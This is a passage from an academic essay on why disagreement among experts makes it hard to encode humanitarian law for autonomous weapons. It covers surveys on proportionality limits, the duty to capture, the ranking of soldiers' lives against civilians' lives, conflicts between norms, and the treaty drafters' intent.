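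No experiment can establish that a value judgement is true, so Statman and his co-authors tested whether the respondents' judgements were reliable. They checked whether respondents agreed with each other, whether their judgements changed with the military value of the target, and whether the three irrelevant factors left them unchanged. They treated agreement as the most important test, though not a sufficient one, since experts can agree on a mistake.

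### What the experts answered

The academics and officers understood the rule. More than 90 per cent of each group accepted the headquarters as a legitimate target, compared with 74 per cent of the public. Both groups chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did. They also tolerated more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, whereas the public's limits for the two targets did not differ reliably.

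The limits that respondents wrote in were far apart.

| | Headquarters: median limit (middle half) | Number who gave a limit | Air base: median limit (middle half) | Number who gave a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 66 | 50 (15 to 100) | 69 |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 99 | 50 (20 to 100) | 99 |
| US public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 196 | 40 (12 to 100) | 160 |

Medians are the right summary because a few answers were enormous. The academics' mean for the headquarters was 2,027 deaths and the officers' was 11,448. The standard deviations suggest that one academic answered roughly 100,000 and one officer roughly a million.

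The last columns for each target matter as much as the medians, because the medians leave out anyone who rejected the target, chose an extreme answer or declined to answer. Fewer than a quarter of the academics and about two fifths of the officers gave a limit for the headquarters. The experts left out may have disagreed more deeply with those who were willing to name a number.

The experts disagreed about the air base even though the medians were equal. A quarter of the academics who gave a limit would have accepted at most 15 deaths, while another quarter would have accepted 100 or more.

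Nationality explained more of the spread than profession or combat experience did. Lawyers did not differ substantially from philosophers, nor did officers who had seen combat differ substantially from those who had not. For the headquarters, the middle half of the American academics' limits spanned 935 deaths, compared with 115 for the other academics. Among officers, the range was 950 for Americans and 83 for Israelis. The Americans' median limits were also higher. The Israel Democracy Institute's article for general readers, *Study Reveals*, presents the Israeli officers' greater restraint as the most interesting result.

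Part of the Americans' wider spread may come from their higher limits, since people become less sensitive to differences as numbers grow. To allow for this, the researchers divided each group's range by its median and proposed, as a practical standard, that the result should be no more than 1. Every group exceeded 1 for both targets. The academics from outside the United States came closest, at 1.15 for the headquarters. The American officers were furthest away, at 5.43 for the same target, even though they came from a single country and were trained in the same law. These ratios imply medians of about 100 deaths for the academics and 175 for the officers.

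The evidence of bias is weaker than the report's summary suggests. Statman and colleagues write that the anchor of 30 influenced the academics and the public but not the officers. The estimates point towards lower limits in those two groups, but the appendix does not mark either effect as statistically significant, even at the loose ten per cent threshold. Two other effects are significant only at that threshold. The academics tolerated more deaths when they read about the headquarters first, and the public tolerated more when the attack was already over. The abstract of the journal article reports that both groups of experts failed to converge and passed the sensitivity test, but mentions no finding about bias. If bias had produced the disagreement, training might remove it, but these weak effects give little reason to expect that.

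### What a fixed cap would do

In the crude encoding of the rules for bombing a building, *t*(*A*) is the greatest civilian harm allowed for an advantage *A*. The experiment held the description of the target constant, so it shows what would happen if a programmer gave *t* a single value for this headquarters.

If planners expect the attack to kill 100 civilians, at least half of the academics who gave a limit would permit it, since their median limit is 125, while at least half of the officers would forbid it, since their median is 50. The quartiles give similar results for other attacks on the same headquarters.

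| Expected deaths | Academics who gave a limit | Officers who gave a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | At least three quarters permit | At least half permit, at least a quarter forbid |
| 100 | At least half permit, at least a quarter forbid | At least half forbid, at least a quarter permit |
| 300 | At least half forbid, at least a quarter permit | At least three quarters forbid |

A cap of 50 would stop the machine from carrying out the attack that would kill 100 people, which at least half the academics would permit, while a cap of 125 would allow it, although at least half the officers would forbid it. Choosing a number in between does not help, because for any attack expected to kill between 51 and 125 people, at least half of one group would oppose whatever the machine does. The academics also disagree among themselves. For any attack expected to kill between 51 and 500 people, at least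 a quarter of the academics who gave a limit would permit it and at least a quarter would forbid it.

The cap would also have to change with the target. In the Israel Democracy Institute article, Sulitzeanu-Kenan describes the missing quantity as a coefficient that converts military value into a number of permitted deaths, and says "nobody can actually say what this number should be". The cap may also have to change with the kind of war. *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, written by former practitioners for Just Security, warns that the procedures it describes for limiting civilian harm come mainly from campaigns against insurgents, and that many would be unworkable against an enemy of similar strength. A cap that an army had tested for years in one kind of war could therefore be wrong for another.

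Some cases are easier. In the invented case of the apartment block, planners expected about five deaths from an attack on a brigade's staff. Nobody has put that case to a sample of experts, but at least three quarters of the academics and officers who gave a limit for the small air base would have accepted 15 deaths or more. Most lawyers would probably agree that five deaths were not excessive, apart from those who accept no civilian deaths at all.

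### Politics and framing

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016), 331 Israeli legal experts gave verdicts instead of numbers. Half were studying for a master's degree in law and half worked in the public or private sector. Each expert read one of 16 versions of a plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza. The versions combined four goals, from punishing a past attack to preventing a severe one by killing senior operatives, with four levels of threat to people's rights. At the highest level of threat, the targets were in a car in a built-up area, and the plan did not mention whether soldiers could arrest them. At the lowest, they were on a motorcycle outside the city, and arrest was not feasible.

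The experts responded to some facts more than others. They were 20 percentage points more likely to give a favourable verdict when the killing was meant to prevent an attack than when it was meant to punish, and 24 points more likely when the car was outside the city, where fewer bystanders were at risk. But the likely severity of the attack being prevented made no detectable difference. This is odd, since the rule weighs harm against advantage, and preventing a worse attack is presumably a greater advantage. The researchers acknowledge that their wording or sample size may explain the result.

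Political preference made a larger difference. Respondents placed themselves on a scale from extreme right to extreme left, which in Israel largely follows attitudes to the Arab-Israeli conflict. With the facts and other personal characteristics held constant, the probability of judging a plan proportionate was 91 per cent for hawks, 78 per cent for people in the centre and 52 per cent for doves. Even experts with similar politics often disagreed, and doves were almost evenly split.

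Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues found no sign that hawks and doves read the facts selectively. Changes in the plan shifted both groups' judgments by similar amounts. The groups seem to have started from different points and then adjusted in the same way, as one would expect of people who apply the same rule with different thresholds. That supports premise (3) of the argument from disagreement, that the conflict would survive more information and care. The support is not conclusive, because nobody can assign political views at random, and hawks may believe that targeted killings prevent more attacks than doves think they do, which would be a factual disagreement. The researchers also suspect that politics would have a smaller effect on real decisions, although they think the effect was strong enough to persist.

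Judges may be less prone to some errors. Van Aaken and Sarel (2022), in *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis*, gave differently worded versions of legal cases to administrative judges, law students and students of other subjects. The wording hardly affected the judges' assessments of proportionality, though other psychological effects did influence the judges in unrelated decisions. The cases concerned constitutional review, where courts ask whether the state has restricted a right too far, so the finding may not apply to war. Judges who resist framing may also still disagree, since one might be consistently strict and another consistently lenient however a case is worded. If expertise removes framing effects but verdicts still vary, carelessness becomes a less plausible explanation for the variation.

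### Whether the experiments measure the right thing

The short stories in the main experiment omit details that a real planner would know, such as how many officers work in the headquarters, how quickly the enemy could replace them and how the attack would affect the next week's fighting. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who commented on the Hebrew report, thinks that part of the disagreement came from different guesses about the military advantage. An academic who imagined that the strike would end the war could reasonably accept more deaths than an officer who expected the staff to move to a reserve bunker. If so, some of the spread is factual disagreement, and a full briefing would reduce it, though the experiment cannot show by how much. Respondents also had no chance to hear one another's reasons, which might have changed some minds.

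Better information would not settle what counts as an advantage. At an expert meeting on proportionality, the ICRC devoted one session to defining the relevant advantage and another to whether the assessment should include protecting one's own forces and civilians. There is similar disagreement about which civilian harms to count. Emanuela-Chiara Gillard wrote a report on the rule for Chatham House, a London research institute, and introduced it in EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium*. In the discussion under her post, she said that planners should count every reasonably foreseeable harm but give less weight to the less likely ones. One commenter replied that the law concerns only harm the attacker expects, meaning harm the attacker thinks likely. Adil Haque objected that an attacker could then ignore a 49 per cent chance of grossly excessive harm, but he also asked Gillard for the legal basis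 for weighting harm by probability.

For a programmer, this is a dispute about how to calculate *H*. If an attack has a 49 per cent chance of killing 200 people and will otherwise kill nobody, the probability-weighted number of deaths is 98, but the most likely number is zero. With a cap of 50 deaths, the machine would hold fire if it used the weighted number and attack if it used the most likely one.

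Another complaint about the main experiment is that it required a number that the law does not. Amichai Cohen, a professor of international law who also commented on the report, describes a view that the rule's drafters left "excessive" vague on purpose and that the real protection for civilians is the duty to take care. As evidence, he notes that in the few cases where international criminal courts convicted anyone of disproportionate attacks, the attackers had also failed to take every precaution. He says no court has ever convicted anyone merely because too many civilians died.

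The demand for a number cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the Israeli lawyers also disagreed, and they only had to answer yes or no or mark a six-point scale. Verdicts on individual attacks also imply limits. A commander who permits an attack expected to kill 40 people and forbids an otherwise identical one expected to kill 200 has a limit somewhere in between, even if he has never thought about where. Cohen's point is stronger as a criticism of how people might use the results. Although a machine needs a threshold, a commander can apply the rule conscientiously without a figure in mind.

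Cohen's view also fits the latitude the law gives commanders. Gillard calls "excessive" a wide but not indeterminate standard, and cites the ICRC's commentary for the "fairly broad margin of judgment" left to attackers who gather the information they should and act reasonably and in good faith. Perhaps, then, the academic who accepts 125 deaths and the officer who stops at 50 are both within the law. In that case designers could lawfully adopt either number, but they would be making a policy choice, as governments do in rules of engagement. Armed forces already make such choices about civilian harm. The military personnel Gillard consulted could not give her examples of excessive harm, partly because the information was secret and partly because their own policies often stop an attack before it reaches the legal limit.

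Experts do agree to some extent about extreme cases. Military manuals contain examples that nobody expects to be disputed, such as bombing a lone fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city. An article in Just Security cites this example from the Chatham House report as plainly excessive. Statman and colleagues accept that experts can recognise such cases and suggest that the drafters of the rule may have had only these in mind. Gillard sees no indication that the imbalance has to be large before an attack is unlawful, so they may disagree about what the rule means as well as how to apply it.

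A rule set could still include the cases at both ends, whichever side is right. How useful that would be depends on how many attacks fall in between. Statman and his co-authors think most do, but their experiment includes no count of real attacks. If air forces usually expect at most one or two civilian deaths from strikes on important targets, far fewer attacks could be in dispute than they suppose. A survey project that its director describes in Just Security adds interviews with military practitioners to find out what commanders consider proportionate and whether their views converge.

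### Proposed remedies

Kremnitzer wants to make the rule less vague. He says planners should state the expected advantage as concretely as they can, if possible as lives saved, so that they weigh lives against lives. He also wants them to ask how many deaths among their own civilians they would accept as justified if the enemy stood to gain a similar advantage. He would permit an attack only if the advantage is significantly more important than the harm, which is stricter than forbidding excessive harm. Because courts have produced little case law, he suggests that experienced commanders, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges hold mock trials to supply some.

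Some of this would help a programmer, since *H* and *A* would at least be measured in the same unit, but the programmer would still need to know how much weight to give each. If an attack is likely to save 50 soldiers and kill 40 civilians, people can agree on both figures and still disagree about whether the lives saved significantly outweigh the lives lost. The test of reversed roles depends on what each planner is prepared to accept, and differences over that may be why the respondents disagreed in the first place.

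Kremnitzer also proposes that armies apply the fuller test used in constitutional law. They would first decide whether the goal is worthy, whether the attack would achieve it and whether a less harmful alternative exists, and only then weigh harm against advantage. In his earlier study with Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Alon, experts approved fewer plans when a plan had to pass every stage, but their politics influenced the result at least as much as when they only weighed harm against advantage. The fuller test may therefore save lives without making verdicts more consistent.

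Cohen would focus on the procedure rather than the number. His list of duties begins with precautions much like those in Article 57, such as gathering intelligence and warning civilians. He adds that the person who knows most about the likely effects should make the decision, and that the army must investigate whenever civilians have died. Cohen and D. Zlotogorski discuss precautions and procedures at length in *Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* (2021), which Zwanenburg (2022) reviewed.

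These duties are easier to verify than a judgement of excess, and software could check compliance with many of them. But two commanders could follow the whole procedure and still disagree about whether the 100 deaths at the headquarters would be excessive. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan also expect that the duty to cause no more harm than necessary will give civilians considerable protection, but they add that researchers still have to test whether experts apply that duty any more reliably than they apply proportionality.

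A follow-up to the main experiment, *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance, and recommends looking at the rule through virtue ethics. Virtue ethics assesses actions by the character they express instead of by a rule or a total of consequences. Judgment of an attack would depend more on whether the commander took the lives of enemy civilians seriously and was reluctant to end them than on whether the toll stayed below some figure. This suits the training of officers, and Statman, who often lectures to them, considers the experiment a very important educational tool, though a poor practical guide. This approach gives a programmer very little to work with, because two conscientious commanders may choose different limits without either showing a defect of character that a rule set could forbid.

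In their reply to the commentators, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman consider a default of not attacking in doubtful cases. They recognise that restraint can also lead to deaths, because an enemy who escapes attack may later kill civilians on the attacker's side. They therefore suggest that states might follow the default in conflicts that do not threaten their existence and otherwise rely on their best judgement, while still refusing attacks that would cause extreme harm. Courts would convict soldiers of disproportionate attacks only in rare cases, as they do now. An army could encode the default for limited conflicts if someone first decided which attacks are doubtful. In a war for the state's survival, the machine would again need a limit for the cases in the middle.

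## Disagreement about which norm prevails

Even if everyone agreed on a limit for civilian deaths, officers could disagree about whether to bomb the brigade headquarters or send in infantry. Bombing would probably kill five residents, while sending in infantry would risk soldiers' lives, and officers could disagree about whether the duty to spare civilians outranks the duty not to waste soldiers' lives. International lawyers have techniques for resolving conflicts between norms, but they disagree about when to use each one.

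### The usual tie-breakers

*Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), a report by a study group of legal experts from the UN's International Law Commission, sets out these techniques. By its definition, two norms conflict if both cover the facts, both bind the parties, and they "point to incompatible decisions so that a choice must be made between them". Interpreters should first try to read the norms as compatible. If that fails, there are three usual tie-breakers.

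- *Higher over lower.* A peremptory norm (*jus cogens*) is one that states cannot set aside by agreement, such as the ban on genocide. It prevails over ordinary treaties and custom.
- *Later over earlier.* When the same states make two treaties on one subject, the earlier treaty applies only as far as it is compatible with the later one.
- *Special over general.* The more specific norm prevails, because it usually takes better account of the circumstances. Lawyers call it the *lex specialis*.

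Each tie-breaker has limits. The study group thought the case for applying the later norm was strongest when both treaties pursued similar aims. If the treaties belong to different fields, their dates may be a poor guide to which norm should prevail. A more specific norm may have to give way if applying it would frustrate the purpose of the general norm or harm third parties who benefit from the general norm. When one norm is more specific but the other is later, the study group says only that lawyers should decide "contextually".

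One of its examples is *Slivenko v. Latvia* (2002). Latvia had a bilateral treaty with Russia before it joined the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights held that Latvia could not use that treaty to limit the Convention, although the treaty was arguably more specific. The court relied on more than the treaties' dates, reasoning that a state that ratifies the Convention accepts that its existing law should conform to it.

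The tie-breakers also may not apply at all. Michaels and Pauwelyn observe in *Conflict of Norms or Conflict of Laws?* (2012) that scholars often want to see international law as a single system partly because this lets them use such rules. A lawyer who sees several partly separate systems has less reason to treat a norm from one as a special version of a norm from another.

### Human rights in war

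In peacetime, human rights law generally allows the police to kill only as a last resort to protect life. Under IHL, soldiers may kill a sleeping enemy soldier. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the human right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life continues to apply in war, but that IHL, as the *lex specialis* (the more specific law), determines which killings are arbitrary.

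Suppose a rebel commander in a civil war spends the night at his sister's flat, in a town that government forces firmly control, and the police could arrest him at the door. Soldiers may shoot him through the window if international humanitarian law (IHL) prevails, but must attempt an arrest if human rights law does. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Lex specialis* treats IHL as the special law on force against lawful targets in wars between states, but acknowledges continuing debate about targeting in civil wars.

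Other accounts give human rights law a larger role. *The interplay between international humanitarian law and international human rights law* holds that the two bodies of law mostly reinforce each other, and that the special-law principle matters only where their norms conflict. In *Hassan*, a case about detention, the European Court of Human Rights interpreted human rights law "against the background" of IHL. A contributor to OUPblog thinks the same approach should logically extend to the right to life. Marcos (2025), in *Making (Logical) Sense of the Interaction between Humanitarian and Human Rights Law*, treats the special-law principle as a priority rule that other considerations can defeat, so IHL normally comes first but human rights law sometimes displaces it. None of these accounts alone settles the rebel commander's case. A judge who follows *Hassan*, for example, still has to decide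 how far the war weakens the duty to attempt an arrest.

Milanovic (2014), in *The Lost Origins of Lex Specialis*, sets out the main points of controversy and the factors behind them. According to *Human Rights in Armed Conflict* (2018), he distinguishes two camps, enthusiasts and sceptics about human rights in war. The enthusiasts accuse the sceptics of being apologists for state power. Some observers think both camps fit their theories to the results they want, and that each notices this only in the other. Leiter had a similar suspicion about some judges.

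Autonomous weapons raise a new question about which body of law should prevail as the more specific one. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) note that IHL permits soldiers to kill lawful targets but never obliges them to. They cite George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, in which he did not shoot an enemy soldier running along a trench because the man was holding up his trousers. The law allowed Orwell to shoot, and a machine that used force whenever the law allowed it would have fired, leaving the man no hope of mercy. Shany and Shereshevsky think losing the choice to spare someone offends human dignity, even if the machine complies with IHL better than soldiers do.

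They then argue that human rights law could be the special law on human control of weapons, reversing the usual ranking. IHL contains no clear rule on the subject, they say, just as it contains little on privacy, while human rights law protects dignity and personal autonomy. They rely partly on a 2019 comment by the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member. The committee thought states should not put autonomous weapons into operation before establishing that their use conforms with the right to life.

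Shany and Shereshevsky admit that the comment raises difficult questions without answering them, that states may reject their argument, and that a weapon's ability to greatly reduce suffering might outweigh the objection. A lawyer who shares Jensen's view that no prohibition now exists could also treat the absence of a rule in IHL as permission. Which body of law is more specific depends on how one describes the subject, since IHL deals more specifically with choosing weapons for battle and human rights law with the dignity of a person who faces a machine.

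### Killing an enemy whom soldiers could capture

Even without human rights law, the rebel commander would have some protection if IHL itself required soldiers to capture him where they could. In *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, Goodman (2013) argues that it sometimes does, because soldiers may not kill an enemy fighter when they could clearly put him out of action just as easily, and without danger to themselves, by wounding or capturing him. In one of his examples, a special forces unit finds an enemy commander in the shower with his back turned and shoots him in the head. In another, soldiers who have cleared a town find a fighter at the bottom of a well with a handgun but no food or rope. Although they have plenty of time to wait, they drop grenades on him.

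Goodman derives this restraint from two articles of Additional Protocol I. Article 35 prohibits methods of warfare that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, which he takes to include manifestly unnecessary killing. Article 41 protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, including a person "in the power of an adverse Party". Goodman argues on Lawfare that the text plainly does not require that person to have surrendered or been wounded.

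Goodman's critics deny that states ever agreed to such a rule. Corn, Blank and colleagues (2013) hold in *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule* that armies may use lethal force as a first resort against enemy fighters who are not *hors de combat*. On Lawfare, they also object that most of Goodman's support comes from commentators rather than states. *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture* (Opinio Juris, 2013) disputes his use of a passage by the scholar Henri Meyrowitz, which concerns weapons that disable a soldier and then inevitably kill him after the battle.

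Goodman concedes that no article protects combatants as explicitly as Article 57 protects civilians. He also acknowledges his critics' claim that armies which prefer capture may do so only as a matter of policy. But he thinks the critics should produce evidence of states doing the opposite and treating it as lawful. He notes that no expert at the ICRC's final meeting on direct participation in hostilities claimed it would be appropriate to kill unarmed enemies whom soldiers could clearly capture without undue risk.

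Schmitt (2013), in *Wound, capture, or kill*, denies any duty to wound or capture, but he would treat fighters whom the enemy has effectively captured as *hors de combat*, and says this would often lead to Goodman's result. The commander in the shower would presumably qualify. The two approaches seem to diverge in a third example of Goodman's, in which planners find that capturing a man in a few weeks would be militarily easier than killing him, but choose to kill him because detaining him would damage diplomatic relations. Nobody has effectively captured him yet, so Schmitt's approach would not protect him.

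Soldiers can respect both a permission to kill and a duty to capture by capturing the enemy. But the two norms conflict over whether killing is lawful, which a machine must determine before it fires. The dispute is also partly about the content of the law, since Schmitt does not accept that the duty exists.

Even a programmer who sided with Goodman would have to choose between versions of his rule. Goodman lists several variables, including who bears the burden of proof, how obvious it must be that killing is unnecessary, and how much risk the attackers must accept. The ICRC's guidance on direct participation contains a similar restraint but does not require attackers to accept additional risk. Israel's Supreme Court, by contrast, held in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings that soldiers should always consider an arrest but need not attempt one when the risk to their lives would be too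 great.

### Soldiers' lives and civilians' lives

Experts also disagree about how much risk soldiers must accept to spare civilians. Bohrer and Osiel (2013), in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, think international law is currently unclear on this. They describe a debate about an ethics code that the philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin proposed in 2005. Kasher and Yadlin give first priority to a state's own civilians and other civilians under its effective control, then to its soldiers, then to foreign civilians outside its control. They argue that a state's duty to protect the people under its control does not end when someone becomes a soldier, and that it may risk a soldier's life only as far as the security of the state and its civilians requires.

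Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in the *New York Review of Books* in 2009. They imagined that Hezbollah had seized an Israeli kibbutz, with Israeli civilians inside in one version and villagers from southern Lebanon in another. They argued that Israeli soldiers should take the same care and accept the same risks in both. In their view, the important moral line in war is between people who fight and people who do not, whatever their nationality. They held that soldiers should bear more of the danger because they have weapons and the training to injure others.

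Suppose that bombing the brigade headquarters would kill five residents, while the raid would kill three of the attackers and no residents. On Kasher and Yadlin's ranking, the attackers should use the bomb, because the residents are foreigners outside the attackers' control. Margalit and Walzer would favour the raid. The philosopher David Luban presumably would too, because he regards all lives as equal in value and the raid would kill fewer people. If the raid would instead kill eight soldiers, counting lives alone would favour the bomb. But according to Bohrer and Osiel, Luban argues that in practice protecting civilians must generally take priority over protecting soldiers when the two conflict.

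Kasher and Yadlin's ranking would give a different answer if the attackers already occupied the town, because the nine residents would then be under the attackers' effective control and would rank above the soldiers. A programmer who adopted the ranking would therefore need a test for effective control, and armies often dispute whether such control exists.

Bohrer and Osiel try to resolve the debate by arguing that each of the three positions best describes the law at one level of command (strategy, the planning of operations, or tactics). This may explain why sensible people disagree so widely. But a rule set would then need three rankings and a way to decide which level a particular attack belongs to.

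Armies also change their priorities during a war. NATO did so twice in Afghanistan without needing a new treaty. In 2009 it began to rely less on air support, and more of its soldiers died. Public dissatisfaction with these losses then led it to rely more on air power again, and civilian casualties rose.

### When a state may not survive

In the 1996 nuclear weapons case, the International Court of Justice had to consider whether the survival of a state could outweigh IHL. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges agreed unanimously that any such threat or use should be compatible with IHL. The court also found that such threat or use would generally be contrary to the rules of armed conflict, but it could not "conclude definitively" whether this was still true in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's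 survival at stake. The general finding and the reservation were in the same paragraph, which passed on the casting vote of the President, Mohammed Bedjaoui, after the judges split seven to seven.

The seven judges who voted against the paragraph had different reasons, and not all of them put survival first. Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma thought that using nuclear weapons was unlawful in all circumstances. Judge Higgins voted against it partly because she thought the court had failed to answer the question. Judge Fleischhauer, who voted for it, thought that IHL and the right of self-defence had equal rank, and that international law had not developed a norm for reconciling them where nuclear weapons were concerned.

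The usual rules for resolving conflicts between norms do not settle which one prevails here. The right of self-defence is in the UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties. Many lawyers regard the basic rules of IHL as peremptory, which would make them prevail even over the Charter, but the court declined to decide whether they are. Others deny that there is a conflict. On the orthodox view, self-defence may give a state a right to fight, while IHL governs how it fights, whatever its reasons. The preamble to Additional Protocol I supports this view, since it requires states to apply the rules in all circumstances, regardless of the causes for which the parties are fighting.

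### Law against morality

Walzer defended the moral basis of this separation in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other, because each side threatens the other and political leaders bear the responsibility for starting the war. In his view, a soldier who joins an unjust invasion does no wrong by fighting if he follows the rules of war.

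In *Killing in War* (2009), the philosopher Jeff McMahan rejected the moral equality of combatants. A bank robber who shoots a guard cannot claim self-defence just because the guard has drawn a gun. Similarly, McMahan argued, people who defend their country against unjust aggression do not lose their right not to be killed by doing so, and the invaders have no moral right to kill them, even in a battle that complies fully with international humanitarian law (IHL). On his account, a person becomes liable to attack by being morally responsible for an unjust threat, so in principle some civilians could be liable and many soldiers are not.

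McMahan nevertheless thinks the law should, at least for now, treat both sides alike. Almost all soldiers believe their cause is just, and no impartial authority can tell them otherwise in time. If the law gave the right to kill only to the just side, both sides would claim it. Soldiers who faced punishment merely for fighting would have less reason to surrender or show restraint. And if the law allowed attacks on civilians who were responsible for an unjust war, armies would abuse the permission. McMahan thinks the law's task is to limit the harm of war, and that it may do this best by permitting some acts that are morally wrong.

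His reasons apply equally to a rule set. If a weapon's permission to fire depended on whether its side was fighting justly, each government would program its weapons to assume that its own side was.

A soldier who accepts McMahan's view can often satisfy both law and morality by following whichever is stricter. If he believes his own side is the aggressor, he can refuse to fire. This may break his orders, but it does not break IHL, which permits him to kill without requiring it. Cases are harder when morality seems to require what the law forbids. Walzer allowed for such cases in what he called a supreme emergency. He thought Britain's bombing of German cities might have been defensible early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory seemed close and Britain had few other means of resisting it, but not once that danger had passed. Walzer accepts the rule against attacking civilians but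 thinks an extreme threat can override it. People who regard the rule as absolute may word it as he does, but they disagree with him about its priority.

### One attack under two orderings

An example shows what a ranking adds to a set of rules. A norm is defeasible if it applies unless a stronger norm supports the opposite verdict. Suppose a machine has three defeasible norms for the attack on the apartment block.

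- **T** (target): if the building is a military objective and the expected civilian harm is not excessive, the attackers may bomb it.
- **C** (civilians): if another method would offer a similar advantage with less civilian harm, they may not bomb it.
- **S** (soldiers): if bombing would spare soldiers who would die under another method, they may bomb it.

The machine identifies the norms whose conditions the facts satisfy and adopts the verdict of the highest-ranking one. Here *X* > *Y* means that *X* prevails over *Y*. Kasher and Yadlin's priorities suggest the ordering S > C > T in this case, while Margalit and Walzer's suggest C > S > T.

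| Facts | Norms that apply | S > C > T | C > S > T |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no alternative to the bomb | T | Permitted | Permitted |
| A raid would spare residents and cost no soldiers | T, C | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A raid would cost soldiers and spare no residents | T, S | Permitted | Permitted |
| A raid would spare residents and cost soldiers | T, C, S | Permitted | Forbidden |

The last row gives the facts of the headquarters case. The two programs contain the same norms and receive the same facts but give opposite verdicts. Engineers who tested them only on the other three situations would find no difference.

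The Protocol does not rank C and S. C comes from Article 57, and a lawyer could base S on the word "feasible" in the same article, arguing that a method that loses too many soldiers is not feasible. Both norms would then come from the same article, so neither would be higher or later than the other. Neither would be more specific, since an alternative can endanger soldiers without sparing any civilians, or spare many civilians without endangering soldiers. When they joined the Protocol, several states declared that "feasible" means practicable in light of all the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations, but this definition does not rank the two kinds of consideration.

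A program that leaves out the ordering would still favor one norm. If C and S have equal rank, the program produces an argument for each verdict and needs an instruction for deadlocks. Instructing it to hold fire has the same result in this case as ranking C first, and instructing it to fall back on T has the same result as ranking S first. Holding fire may be the better default, because the attackers can still bomb tomorrow, but the program's designers would have to defend that choice against officers who put their soldiers first.

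Designers could instead encode the tie-breakers and let the program derive the ordering. They would then have to rank the tie-breakers for cases where the later norm is not the more specific one. If Marcos is right that the special-law principle can be defeated, they would also need to specify what defeats it. The International Law Commission's study group left these questions to context. This supports premise (4) of the argument from disagreement, that no procedure for choosing among the answers is undisputed.

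### Priorities that vary from case to case

Some philosophers would reject both orderings. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W.D. Ross argued that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, with no fixed order among them. Which duty prevails depends on the circumstances, so people have to judge each case. Jonathan Dancy defended a more radical position, particularism, in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). He argued that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another. If priorities vary from case to case, no general ordering of C and S is correct.

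An officer might choose the raid if one of their soldiers would die in it and the bomb would kill all nine residents. If forty soldiers would die in the raid and the bomb would kill one resident, the same officer might choose the bomb. This seems reasonable, but neither ordering in the table produces both choices. A programmer could make the order depend on the ratio of civilian to military deaths, but this would introduce another disputed threshold. The particularist would then point to other facts that might matter, such as whether the soldiers are conscripts or the residents ignored a warning to leave. Whether such a list could be complete is a question about codifiability.

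The particularist view also gives the designers some help, because officers who disagree about how to rank the two duties in general may still agree about many attacks. Both Kasher and Walzer might send one soldier into danger to save a building full of children, whatever their published rankings imply. Designers could encode such verdicts without choosing a general order, but they would still need an answer for an attack that forces a choice between protecting five residents and protecting three soldiers.

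## Disagreement about what lawmakers intended

Additional Protocol I does not rank residents' lives against soldiers' lives or set a date on which a part-time guard becomes an ordinary civilian again. Lawyers often try to fill such gaps by asking what the treaty's drafters meant. But the delegates of 1977 were divided on some of the points that lawyers now dispute, and treaty law gives records of negotiations only a secondary role. A programmer who looks to those records for an answer to encode may therefore still have to take sides.

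### How lawyers read treaties

The accepted rules for interpreting treaties are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The Convention came into force in 1980 and does not cover earlier treaties, but international courts regard these rules as customary law and apply them to older treaties too. Under Article 31, an interpreter reads a treaty in good faith and gives its terms their ordinary meaning "in their context and in the light of its object and purpose". The context includes the preamble and any agreement about the treaty that all the parties made when they concluded it. The interpreter also considers whether the parties have since agreed on a meaning, expressly or through their practice.

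Article 32 covers the preparatory work, which means the drafts, proposals, speeches and minutes of the negotiations. An interpreter may use this material to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, but may use it to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. At the Vienna conference, the United States proposed giving preparatory work the same weight as the text, but the other delegations rejected this by a large majority.

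The International Law Commission, which had prepared the draft, treated the text as the authentic expression of what the parties intended. Many of the Protocol's 175 parties took no part in negotiating it, some because they did not yet exist. They agreed to the text without agreeing to other states' speeches about it, so relying on those speeches may also be unfair to them. A lawyer who thinks the delegates used "for such time as" in an unusual sense would have to establish, under Article 31(4), that the parties intended that sense, and one delegation's speech would not be enough to do so.

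The ordinary meaning of "excessive" is probably unclear enough to allow interpreters to consult the drafting records. Experts who read the word in good faith have set limits that differ by hundreds of deaths for the same target.

### Whether a conference can have an intention

Max Radin, an American law professor, doubted that legislators share an intention that can be found. In *Statutory Interpretation* (1930) he pointed out that two or three people draft a statute and that the majority who vote for it may have different ideas of what it will do. He thought it extremely unlikely that several hundred legislators had the same particular situations in mind. On the council that banned vehicles from the park, one member may have worried about noise, another about accidents, and a third may have voted yes as a favour to a colleague, without any of them thinking about toy cars.

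The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle added an argument from voting theory in *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992). A majority may have no clear preferences even if every member does. For example, three equal blocs of states might have to choose between a total ban on attacks expected to kill civilians, a ban on excessive harm, and no rule.

- The first bloc prefers the total ban, then the ban on excessive harm, then no rule.
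- The second prefers the ban on excessive harm, then no rule, then the total ban.
- The third prefers no rule, then the total ban, which it expects everyone to ignore, then the ban on excessive harm, which a court might enforce.

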